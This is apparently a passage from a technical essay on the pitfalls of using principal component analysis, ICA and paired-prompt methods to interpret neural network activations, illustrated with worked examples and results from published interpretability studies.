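| 2 | 24% | Equal | 98% |
| 3 | 2% | Opposite | 0% |
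| 4 | 1% | Equal | 2% |

The score on the first component rises steadily with x, so a researcher could accurately describe the component as "how positive or negative the input is". But x² is the same for x and −x, and the component has no effect on the output. The output direction (1, 1, 2, 2) doesn't exactly match any component; its cosine similarity with the second is about 0.85.

The output weights can show which direction matters, but the post argues that reading it off them gets much harder when a layer performs many calculations in superposition. In its hypothetical example, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each. The ten-dimensional spaces must overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each matters. Many of the directions that a decomposition finds would then look related to some task even though the network doesn't use them.

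A commenter replied that activations carry meaning that weights alone lack. Weights can show how a classifier separates A from B, but not what A and B are, and the same weights might be safe on one set of inputs and dangerous on another. This is a good reason to keep studying activations, but it doesn't show that studying them in isolation is enough. The post recommends adding information from weights, gradients or other layers. In the x² example, we need the activations to know which inputs occur, and the output weights to know that the sign of those inputs is irrelevant.

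### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Both σₖ² and gₖ depend on the inputs, so a component that hardly matters on one dataset may matter on another. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in two-layer transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network must find the most recent bracket that is still open.

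In attention, each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the first attends to the second. Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences and found their leading directions by singular value decomposition. They then projected all queries and keys onto these directions while the network ran, and compared its predictions with the original network's.

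When the simplified network kept only four dimensions, it made the same prediction as the original almost every time on new sequences with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, a version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The simplified vectors seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lose finer distinctions.

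Larger models trained to complete Java code gave similar results. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, but deeper nesting in Java code did not increase the number of changed predictions. The gap between languages was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one particular head reduced agreement with the original model on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. That head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

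Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The training sequences may not have varied enough along the missing directions. If so, fitting the decomposition to more varied inputs would help. Alternatively, the network may represent some necessary features weakly on all inputs, like the hard feature in the bit task. Their experiments used small models, simplified only one part at a time, and don't settle which explanation is right. But the results show that agreement on familiar data is a weak test of whether the discarded components matter.

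### Weighting directions by their effect

Ranking components by gₖ²σₖ² instead of σₖ² would move unused ones down the list, but it can't separate used and unused directions mixed in one component. Joint activation–gradient PCA chooses new directions using both activations and gradients. One way to do this starts with whitening, which divides each score by its standard deviation so that every component has variance one. The slope along a whitened component is gₖσₖ, and its square is the component's contribution to the output variance.

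Let C be the covariance matrix of the activations and G the average of ggᵀ over the data, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. The new directions, in whitened coordinates, are the eigenvectors of:

C^½ G C^½

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the largest estimated effect on the output. In the x² example, the gradient is (1, 1, 2, 2) for every input, so only one eigenvalue is nonzero. The score on its eigenvector is proportional to the quantity that PCA missed, x² − 2, which is the output minus its mean.

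These directions are harder to compare with embeddings, because each corresponds to two vectors in the original space. In the example, (1, 1, 2, 2) is the vector used to compute the score, but as the score rises, the activations move on average along (3, 3, 2, 2). For a principal component, these two vectors are the same.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to a whole network, working backwards from the last layer. At each earlier layer, they run PCA, drop directions with almost no variance and whiten the rest. For each input, they then compute the derivative of every feature in the next layer with respect to every direction in the current one. A singular value decomposition of these derivatives gives new directions, ordered by their effect on the next layer. The researchers drop directions with almost no effect and scale the others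 by importance, and this scaling carries over to the layer before.

They tested the method on five small transformers that add two numbers modulo 113. In the middle layer, they counted about 14 irrelevant directions among the principal components across the five models, and three in the new basis. However, the new basis's directions were not clearly easier to interpret. A good direction for this task follows a single frequency, and the new basis had no more such directions than PCA did in four of the five models.

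The method did better on small networks that classify photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. It found one direction per layer that separates animals from vehicles, while PCA spread the distinction over several components. The direction in the final layer ranked a random animal and a random vehicle in the right order 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the network's own output. The animal–vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction. To check whether the rest was noise, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each image's score with the average for its true category, and the network's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

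On GPT-2 small, the new basis was no more interpretable than the PCA basis. In a middle layer, its first four directions tracked the token's position, as PCA's leading components do, and most of a random sample of the others had no clear meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions between neighbouring layers in either basis with limited loss of performance. The new basis had a slight, noisy advantage.

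One possible reason is superposition. Like PCA, the method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If a language model represents many more features than that, knowing which directions affect the output won't separate features that share those directions.

Interventions can confirm that a network uses a direction, but researchers first have to choose which direction to test. Lampinen and colleagues point out that they usually choose with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test a low-variance feature. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the effects of others that contribute to the same behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible, over widely varied inputs, and checking whether the known features account for all of it.

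## When does a principal component match a single concept?

A principal component matches a single concept when the concept's direction is perpendicular to every other feature's, its strength is uncorrelated with theirs, and no other component has the same variance. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, and a component can look meaningful even when they fail.

### The recovery conditions

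Suppose that an activation is the mean plus a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = μ + Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length one, and aᵢ is the feature's strength on this input, measured from its average. The covariance matrix of the activations is then:

C = Σᵢⱼ Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) vᵢvⱼᵀ

If the strengths are uncorrelated, only the terms with i = j remain. Multiplying C by one of the feature directions gives:

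Cvⱼ = Σᵢ Var(aᵢ) (vᵢ · vⱼ) vᵢ

If the directions are also perpendicular, every dot product is zero except vⱼ · vⱼ = 1, which leaves Cvⱼ = Var(aⱼ)vⱼ. So vⱼ is an eigenvector of C, and its eigenvalue is the feature's variance. If the variances all differ, C has no other eigenvectors apart from changes of sign and length, so PCA returns the feature directions, ranked by variance.

One feature can meet the conditions even if the others don't. If v₁ is perpendicular to all the other directions and a₁ is uncorrelated with all the other strengths, then v₁ is an eigenvector however much the remaining features overlap. Noise that is equally strong in every direction doesn't change the eigenvectors, because it adds the same amount to every eigenvalue.

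The output of PCA can't show whether the features meet the first two conditions, because PCA produces perpendicular components with uncorrelated scores whatever the features are like.

### How the conditions fail

If two perpendicular features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, every direction in their plane has the same variance, because a direction at angle θ from the first feature has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Sampling noise then determines the principal components. For example, the strengths of the two features might have a chance correlation of 0.02, which is typical for 2,500 independent inputs. If their sample variances are equal, the components are the sum and difference of the features, with eigenvalues of 1.02 and 0.98, and both lie 45° from the feature axes.

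More data would remove a chance correlation but not a real one. If the correlation is 0.5, C has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The components are again the sum and difference, with eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5. Suppose the features are "legal text" and "formal text". The first component measures how legal and formal a text is overall, and the second measures which of the two is stronger. A researcher who looked at the top-scoring texts could reasonably call the first component "formality" and miss that it measures legal content equally.

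Unequal variances reduce the mixing. With variances of 4 and 1 and the same correlation, the first component is about 17° from the higher-variance feature. The correlation depends on the dataset, so components from the same network can mix the features more or less when the inputs change.

If the features are instead independent, each with a variance of 1, but their directions are 60° apart, the first component lies halfway between those directions, 30° from each, with an eigenvalue of 1 + cos 60° = 1.5. The second lies along their difference, with an eigenvalue of 0.5. These eigenvalues are the same as in the correlated example, so a rotation makes the two covariance matrices identical. PCA therefore can't distinguish correlated features at right angles from independent features whose directions are not at right angles.

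Superposition makes overlap between feature directions unavoidable. Suppose three independent features share a plane, with 120° between their directions. If their variances are equal, C is a multiple of the identity matrix and PCA has no preferred direction. If the variances are 3, 2 and 1, the first component is 15° from the strongest feature's axis. The second component is 45° from the axis of the feature with variance 2, but only 15° from that of the weakest feature, so a component's rank may not match the rank of the feature it is closest to.

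Concepts that exclude one another are a common source of correlation. Suppose each text is in English, French or German, in proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that each language adds its own perpendicular direction of the same length. A text in English can't also be in French, so the strengths of the three directions are negatively correlated. The first component weights the languages in the ratio 1 to −0.76 to −0.24, so it contrasts English with the other two. The second mainly contrasts French with German. With ten equally common languages, nine components would have equal variance, and there would be no unique way to choose them. No language gets its own component in either case, even though the network represents each one with a separate direction.

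### Close eigenvalues and unstable components

A researcher computes components from a sample, so their directions contain sampling error. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits this error. In the version by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the angle θ between the true component k and its estimate satisfies:

sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / min(λₖ₋₁ − λₖ, λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

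C is the covariance matrix over all inputs of the relevant kind, and Ĉ is the sample's covariance matrix. ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of their difference. The denominator is the gap between λₖ and the nearest other eigenvalue, so the guarantee weakens as the gap shrinks.

For example, suppose the eigenvalues are 20, 5, 4.9 and 1, and the error ‖Ĉ − C‖ is 0.3. The first component has a gap of 15, so its estimate is at most about 2° off. The second has a gap of 0.1, so the bound on the sine of its error angle is 6. Since a sine never exceeds 1, the estimate could be off by any angle.

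The second and third components can get mixed up in this example. With 10,000 independent, normally distributed inputs, each of the two sample variances typically misses its true value by about 0.07, which is enough to reverse their order. The sample covariance between the two directions is typically about 0.05, half the gap between the true variances, so each estimated component can also be a blend of the two directions. Activations from neighbouring tokens are not independent, so 10,000 tokens usually contain less information than 10,000 independent inputs.

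Two components can swap completely when the error is only slightly more than half the gap between their eigenvalues. Yu and colleagues give an example with true eigenvalues of 3 and 1, where the sample values along the same two axes are slightly below 2 and exactly 2. The estimated first component is then the true second one, at 90° to the true first.

The plane containing both components can still be stable. The theorem also applies to a block of q neighbouring components if the numerator is multiplied by √q and the gap is measured from the block to the nearest eigenvalue outside it. For the second and third components together, the gap is 4.9 − 1 = 3.9, and the estimated plane is at most about 13° from the true one. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) notes that the original theorem concerns subspaces because individual eigenvectors are not uniquely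 determined when eigenvalues repeat.

Splitting the data in half is a simple way to test whether components are stable. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* applies this test to brain responses to images, comparing components from the two halves by cosine similarity. After a model had separated signal from noise, about the first four signal components and the first 12 noise components were highly reliable. For noise components 20 to 100, the similarity fluctuated but stayed above zero on average. The suggested reason is that these components have nearly equal eigenvalues, so their order is easily disturbed. Comparing only components of the same rank can therefore underestimate how much the halves have in common.

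### Components that survive retraining

Word vectors allow a stricter test because a researcher can retrain the whole model. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, trained two fastText models on the Russian Wikipedia with the same settings and 100 coordinates per vector. Such models learn from dot products between vectors, which don't change if we rotate the whole space. Two training runs can therefore produce nearly the same similarities between words but completely different coordinates.

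Zobnin scaled every word vector to length one and computed the singular value decomposition, apparently without subtracting the mean. For each component, he combined the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring words into one set and compared these sets between the two models. The leading components shared many more words than the raw coordinates did and kept almost the same order. Later components had very similar singular values and didn't match reliably, as we would expect from the Davis–Kahan bound.

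In several Russian models, many of the leading components had recognisable word lists, including function words, foreign words, first names and surnames, and particular grammatical forms. Others reflected the source of the text, such as Wikipedia discussion pages. Zobnin also proposed a numerical measure of interpretability, which is high if similar words have similar scores on a component. For a principal component, however, this measure equals the fourth power of its singular value, so it is always higher for the leading components. The word lists are therefore better evidence that people can interpret these components. Zobnin also tried to generate descriptions automatically from grammatical and semantic tags, but the results were disappointing.

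*Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (Musil, 2019) used part-of-speech labels instead of word lists. Musil took Czech word embeddings from models that translate between Czech and English and correlated their principal components with these labels. In a recurrent model's encoder, which reads Czech, the first component separated verbs from nouns. In the corresponding decoder, which writes Czech, the first component separated adjectives from nouns, and the second separated verbs from both. The encoder's pattern appeared in all three runs with different random starting values, apart from arbitrary changes of sign.

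A classifier could predict part of speech from all the translation and word2vec embeddings with 93% to 98% accuracy, but the first two components of the word2vec embeddings had little to do with part of speech. Information can therefore be easy to extract from a model's embeddings without matching their leading components. Even where the leading components of the translation embeddings did match part of speech, they were contrasts between classes, much like the language components above.

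### Why ordered data produce waves

A component can be stable and show a recognisable pattern without matching a single concept, because PCA reliably produces waves from data that contain none. The blogger Konstantin (2012) ran PCA on 1,000 copies of one random vector, each shifted by a random distance, with the numbers pushed off one end reappearing at the other. The leading components were sine and cosine waves, although the original vector was a series of random steps.

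The random shifts make the covariance between coordinates i and j depend only on the distance between them. Write it as k(i − j). For a wave with frequency ω that fits a whole number of times around the vector:

Σⱼ k(i − j) cos(ωj) = cos(ωi) Σₘ k(m) cos(ωm)

The second sum runs over all distances m and doesn't depend on i, so multiplying the wave by the covariance matrix only scales it by a constant, which makes the wave an eigenvector. A sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so the two span a plane in which PCA can choose any pair of perpendicular axes. If k falls off smoothly with distance, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues.

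The coordinates of a network's activations have no natural order, but the inputs often do, for example when they are years, temperatures or positions in a text. The scores are eigenvectors of the matrix of dot products between centred activations, so in this case the waves appear in the scores. Five activations are enough to show it:

(0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1)

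They could stand for "freezing", "cold", "mild", "warm" and "hot", with one more direction switched on at each step. Up to sign, the first three components give these scores:

| Component | Freezing | Cold | Mild | Warm | Hot | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.97 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.44 | −0.17 | −0.54 | −0.17 | 0.44 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.23 | −0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | −0.23 | 10% |

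The first component follows the temperature. The second separates both extremes from the middle, so a researcher might call it "extremeness", but there is no separate feature for extremeness, and none of the four coordinates goes down as the temperature rises. The third component changes direction twice. If we plot the second component against the first, the five points form an arch.

Statisticians call this arch the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes studied it in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), using the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 questions in 2005. They used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances between them match their differences. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA on the votes gave a similar picture.

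Diaconis and colleagues explain the horseshoe with a model in which legislators are ordered on a line from left to right and each bill divides the line at one point. Two legislators disagree on a bill only if the dividing point falls between them. The temperature example has the same structure, with coordinates in place of bills. They prove that an ordering produces a horseshoe when only the distances between nearby points are accurate. The order along the curve can therefore be real even though the bend itself has no meaning.

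Shinn's "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis" (2023) describes the same problem in neuroscience, where recordings usually change smoothly over time. Dyer and Kording's commentary "Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best" (2024) adds that very different smooth datasets can have similar components, which makes it hard to give the components a specific meaning.

A random walk in a space with many dimensions can also produce these waves, because its independent steps are nearly perpendicular, like the steps in the temperature example. As the number of steps grows, the share of variance explained by component k approaches 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A researcher could therefore find three smooth components that explain 83% of the variance in a random path. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a blog post, describes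 such curves in PCA plots of a network's parameters during training and cites a 2018 paper on random walks that explains them.

The positions of the points can sometimes distinguish a real second variable from a horseshoe. In embeddings from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, Musil interprets the first component as polarity and the second as intensity. Strongly positive and strongly negative words are both at the intense end, as they would be in a horseshoe. But the Czech words for "absolutely" and "biggest" are also intense but neutral in polarity, and the words as a whole fill a triangle instead of following a curve. A single ordering from negative to positive doesn't explain why some neutral words are intense, so the second component probably contains additional information.

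### Tests that expose the waves

A commenter on the forum post *the purposeful drunkard* proposes a permutation test, which involves shuffling the data to break the correlations, repeating PCA many times and checking whether the real eigenvalues are larger than those from the shuffled data. This can show that the data have some structure. However, shuffling each coordinate separately also destroys the smoothness that creates the waves, so a random walk would easily pass.

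A better comparison uses artificial data that vary as smoothly as the real data. The researcher can generate random walks with the same number of steps and similar step sizes, or randomise the phases of each coordinate's Fourier transform. The researcher must randomise the phases separately for each coordinate, because using the same random phases for all of them leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. If the artificial data produce similar waves with similar explained variance, the waves in the real data are not evidence of an oscillation.

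Another check is to analyze the differences between consecutive activations. A related problem occurs in economics, where a few components can appear to explain everything in a set of series that drift over time, even if the series have no common cause. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) recommends always comparing an analysis of the original values with one of their differences. In the temperature example, the differences are four perpendicular vectors of equal length, so no component stands out. If the activations went around a circle in equal steps, the differences would too, and two components would still explain all the variance. Taking differences also amplifies noise, so when the activations are noisy, the disappearance of a wave is weaker evidence against it.

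### What independent component analysis adds

PCA uses only the mean and the covariance matrix, which leave out much of the shape of the data. Dyer and Kording give three two-dimensional datasets with the same principal components: a single oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses some of the information that PCA leaves out.

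*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) describes the usual ICA procedure. It whitens the data, as activation–gradient PCA does, then rotates the result until the scores along each axis are as far from a normal distribution as possible. The rotation maximizes non-normality because, by the central limit theorem, a mixture of independent variables tends to look more normal than the variables themselves.

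Independent component analysis (ICA) can separate features of equal variance. Suppose two independent features each take the values +1 and −1 equally often. Every direction in their plane has variance 1, but the average fourth power of the score is 1 along a feature and 2 halfway between the features. A normal distribution with the same variance would give 3, so ICA finds the features, whose scores are furthest from normal.

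The contrast is much greater for sparse features. If two independent features are each active on 1% of inputs, and we scale them to variance 1, the average fourth power is about 98 along each feature and 50 along the direction halfway between them. This method can't separate normally distributed features, because rotating them doesn't change their joint distribution. ICA can therefore handle at most one such feature.

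ICA also handles independent features that aren't perpendicular. In the example with directions 60° apart, whitening shrinks the plane along the sum and stretches it along the difference, which makes the two feature directions perpendicular. ICA then only has to find the right rotation.

ICA still can't recover correlated features exactly, because its scores are uncorrelated and can't equal two feature strengths that have a correlation of 0.5. Standard ICA also doesn't solve superposition, because it returns no more components than there are dimensions. If one direction has a huge spike at the first token, its scores are about as far from normally distributed as scores can be, so ICA may use a component for the spike unless the researcher removes the first-token rows beforehand.

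As with activation–gradient PCA, the vector used to compute a score can differ from the one along which the activation moves. In the 60° example, the vector used to compute the first feature's score must be perpendicular to the second feature, so it is 30° away from the first. The activation moves along the first feature itself, so that is the vector to compare with embeddings.

### ICA on filters, words and images

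In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared PCA and ICA on a layer whose properties they knew. They built it from 28 Gabor filters, which respond to striped patterns and resemble filters in the first layers of image networks. The filters differed in the frequency, angle and phase of the stripes (phase is where the light and dark bands fall).

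For each component, they chose 32 points between its lowest and highest scores and generated an image whose activations matched each point. They then judged which property changed along the series. PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle, whether they kept three components or six. ICA found all three properties in both cases. Non-negative matrix factorisation and locally linear embedding found none.

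Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed angle because its components must be perpendicular. Their ICA routine supports this explanation because it first reduces the data to the leading principal components, so with three components both methods worked in the same three-dimensional subspace. Angle was visible in that subspace, but none of PCA's components lined up with it. Still, the experiment used a single set of filters, and frequency, angle and phase don't have to correspond to straight directions.

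They also applied both methods to InceptionV1, an image classifier, using one activation from a random position in each of a million photographs. They expected to find seven properties, based on earlier work on its individual neurons: the three Gabor properties and four colour contrasts. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in each of the first two layers. PCA missed the contrast between green and red in both layers, and also missed frequency in the first.

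These counts depend on human judgment. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to notice a change they expect, and they published the images so that others could check. They did not test the later layers, where nobody had such a clear list of expected properties.

Yamagiwa and colleagues found a similar advantage for ICA in word vectors. In 300-dimensional vectors, one independent component had "cars" and "ferrari" among its top words, and another was related to Italy. "Ferrari" scored highly on both, so two components captured much of its meaning.

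They then asked whether the same components appear in separately trained models. They took fastText vectors for 50,000 words in each of seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and ran ICA on each language separately. They used translations only afterwards, to match the components by correlating the scores of words with the same meaning. The independent components matched clearly between languages, including those for first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals, while the principal components matched less well.

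ICA also gave a better match than PCA between fastText and 100,000 contextual embeddings from BERT, and among five image models. Picking the best match for every component raises the correlations somewhat even for unrelated data, but this happens with both methods, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. The repeated matches are good evidence that the ICA axes are not arbitrary rotations, but they aren't good evidence that the networks use those axes.

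### A checklist for a single component

1. **Look at the eigenvalues on both sides.** If a neighbour is close, describe the two components together as a plane until a stability test separates them.
2. **Split the inputs and repeat PCA.** Put whole texts or images in one half or the other, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. Compare components by absolute cosine similarity and blocks of components by the angles between their subspaces. If only the subspace is stable, don't name the axes.
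3. **Plot the scores against those of neighbouring components.** Clusters or spikes that lie at an angle to the axes suggest that each component mixes several features.
4. **Find inputs where related concepts come apart.** To decide whether a component represents formality or legal language, score informal texts about law and formal texts about other subjects.
5. **Check for an ordering in the inputs.** If each successive component has one more bend than the last when plotted against that ordering, compare it with smooth artificial data and repeat the analysis on differences.
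6. **Run ICA within the same leading subspace.** If its directions are far from the principal components but recur when the data are split, the principal components are probably mixtures.
7. **Repeat the analysis on another run of the model, if one exists.** Match the components by their scores on the same inputs, since the coordinates of two separately trained networks don't correspond.

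## Do carefully chosen inputs give clearer components?

Carefully chosen inputs often give clearer components, because a researcher can hold most properties constant and let one concept vary. The concept then accounts for much of the variance, so it appears as the first component. But the researcher's choices determine the explained variance, so it is a poor measure of how prominent the concept is on ordinary inputs.

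Rare features add little variance. A concept that shifts the activation by a vector of length 4 contributes a variance of only 0.16 if it occurs in 1% of the inputs, but 4 if it occurs in half of them. Using similar sentences throughout might also cut the largest other source of variance from 3 to 0.5. The concept would then move from far down the list of components to first place, although the network represents it in the same way. A balanced design, such as one that includes informal legal texts as often as formal ones, can also remove correlations between features, which is one of the conditions for recovering them.

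Narrow inputs don't make components much clearer if they lack a contrast. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023) applied PCA separately to each of four concepts in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Removing each of the top five components in turn mostly produced no coherent change in the images. If every input is about the same concept, that concept hardly varies, so the components reflect other differences between the inputs.

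### Differences between paired prompts

One way to create a contrast is to write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept being studied, then run PCA on the differences between each pair's activations. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) introduced a version of this called Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT).

To study a concept such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues use a template to ask the model how much truthfulness each text contains, and save the activation at the template's last token. To study a behaviour such as honesty, they combine the same question and answer with two different instructions, only one of which is to be honest. They cut the answer off after each token in turn and save the activation at the last token kept. In both cases they run PCA on the differences between paired activations. The first component is the "reading vector", and its dot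 product with a new activation is the score for the concept. They say that 5 to 128 stimuli are typically enough.

The order of subtraction matters because PCA centres its data. Write the difference for pair i as:

dᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ = δ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ⁺ is the activation with the concept and xᵢ⁻ the one without it. δ is the average difference, and eᵢ is the deviation of this pair from the average. If the researcher always subtracts in the same order, centring removes δ, which is the concept itself, and PCA analyzes only the deviations. For behaviours, LAT avoids this by reversing the sign of every other difference, and a random order has the same effect. The average is then close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing, and the covariance matrix is approximately:

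δδᵀ + Σ

Σ is the covariance matrix of the deviations. Suppose δ = (3, 0) and the deviations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second. With a fixed order, the first component points along the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept but explains 80% of the variance. With alternating signs, the variances are 10 and 4, so the first component points along the concept and explains 71%.

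A simpler method is to average the differences in a fixed order, which gives δ directly and is the same as subtracting one class's mean from the other's. If the deviations had a variance of 12 along the second coordinate instead of 4, PCA would return that coordinate even with alternating signs. The mean difference would still point roughly the right way, with a typical error of about 7° for 100 pairs. PCA has the advantage of needing only the pairing of the prompts, because dᵢ and −dᵢ contribute equally to the covariance. The researcher still needs a few labelled examples to decide which end of the component means "honest". When labels are available, the mean difference is usually the safer choice. The benchmark AxBench compares the two methods directly.

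Pairing prompts helps only if the prompts in each pair are matched. If a researcher draws both prompts at random from one set, the covariance matrix of the differences is 2C, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations, so the components are the same as those from ordinary PCA, apart from sampling error. This agrees with Zou and colleagues' observation that pairing can help when the two stimuli are similar except for the target concept.

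Zou and colleagues tested LAT on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. Three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat averaged 32.3% under the standard evaluation and 47.2% under a heuristic one. Choosing answers by LAT's truthfulness score raised the average to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which of three stimulus sets was used to compute the reading vector. The 13-billion-parameter model, however, scored between 49.6% and 54.2% with LAT, compared with 50.3% with the heuristic. Zou and colleagues point out that such accuracy establishes only a correlation between the activations and the concept.

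### When the pairs differ in something else

Subtracting one activation from another cancels only what the two share, so all their other differences remain. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *The Geometry of Concepts* when they looked for parallelograms in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, such as the classic example in which the vector from "man" to "woman" should match the vector from "king" to "queen". They computed differences between related words, such as countries and their capitals, and found that few sets of four words nearly formed a parallelogram.

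In the model's layer 0, the first component of these differences mainly encoded how much the last tokens of the two words differed in length. "Switzerland" and "Bern" have the same country-capital relation as "Austria" and "Vienna", but differ much more in length. Centring makes the problem worse when all the pairs have the same relation and order, because it subtracts the shared relation and leaves the variation in length.

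Li and colleagues call such directions distractors and remove them with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). This method uses labels for the relations, such as "country to capital" or "male to female". It looks for directions u that maximise:

uᵀBu / uᵀWu

B is the covariance matrix of the relations' average differences, and W is the covariance matrix of the differences within a relation. The change in length varies a lot among pairs with the same relation, which makes the denominator large, so LDA gives it little weight. After this projection, the differences formed much tighter clusters, and the parallelograms and trapezoids became visible.

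LDA can't remove a distractor that varies consistently with the relation. If the pairs were singular and plural nouns, most plurals would be longer, and the change in length would also increase the variance between groups. LDA can also separate groups whose members have nothing in common. When there are fewer word pairs than dimensions, some directions have no variance within the groups, so the ratio of between-group to within-group variance can become infinite even for random labels. Tight clusters are convincing only if they also appear in word pairs that LDA wasn't fitted to. Some of the distractors in Gemma had no clear linguistic meaning, so researchers can't always list distractors in advance and match the word pairs on them.

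### Averages per condition

Another way to suppress unwanted variation is to sort the inputs into conditions, average the activations within each condition and run PCA on the averages. Averaging n independent inputs divides the variance within a condition by n but preserves the differences between conditions. If those differences make up 1% of the variance in single activations, averaging 100 inputs per condition raises their share to about 50%. A component's explained variance therefore measures variation among the averages and gives little information about individual activations.

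Centring subtracts the average of all the conditions, so k conditions give at most k − 1 components. With two conditions, the only component is the difference between their means. With more, PCA finds the contrasts with the greatest variance, which need not match any comparison the researcher intended.

The seven days of the week are a well-known example. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues computed components from the activations for the day names in layer 30 of Mistral 7B. On the top two components, the days form a heptagon in calendar order. Choosing only these seven inputs doesn't explain the calendar order. If all the days were equally far apart, six components would each explain a sixth of the variance, and no order would be preferred. Seven points can be ordered around a circle in 360 ways, ignoring direction, so calendar order is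 unlikely to appear by chance.

Engels and colleagues then projected phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" onto the same plane. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers combined the seven days with 22 clock times in the sentence "It was {time} on {day}." Adding the clock times moved the circle of weekdays to the second and third components. The first component now followed the clock time, with 99% of its variance between hours.

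The plane was fitted only to weekdays, and about 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside it. Within the plane, a clock time shifted a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Because the plane leaves out nearly all the variation in clock time, the small shifts within it are easy to overinterpret.

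An intervention by Gupta and colleagues supported this reading. They gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation of the day halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift along the part of the early–late difference outside the plane moved the prediction by 1.8 hours in one direction and 1.1 in the other. A shift of the same length in a random direction had almost no effect.

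Steering the model around the circle at layer 2 changed the output little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states instead of a continuous scale. Part of this effect came from the logits of the day names, but a weaker version remained without them. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave smoother changes, so the depth of an intervention can affect whether a representation appears continuous.

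The circle was much less distinct in natural text. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 web excerpts that ended in a day name, fitted the plane on a third of them and examined the rest. The typical scatter within a day was 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each one. This extension of paired prompts from two versions to seven reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii, because the preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together.

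Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used condition averages to follow a decision over time. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others half the time. The player tries a button in each of 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 50 games at each of two reasoning levels and averaged the activations of the last five reasoning tokens in each round.

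They then averaged these activations across games for every combination of round, chosen button and reasoning level, and ran PCA on the averages. In layer 1, the top four components explained more than 60% of the variance at both reasoning levels. With 50 games and four buttons, a typical average includes a dozen games at most, so some noise probably remains.

In one example game, the evidence switched from favoring button C to favoring button A around round 11. With high reasoning effort, the activations left the region typical of C in round 12 and settled near A from round 14. With low effort, they stayed near C throughout. Guiomar and colleagues measured these distances in the full 2,880-dimensional space and used the components only to draw the path, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of components.

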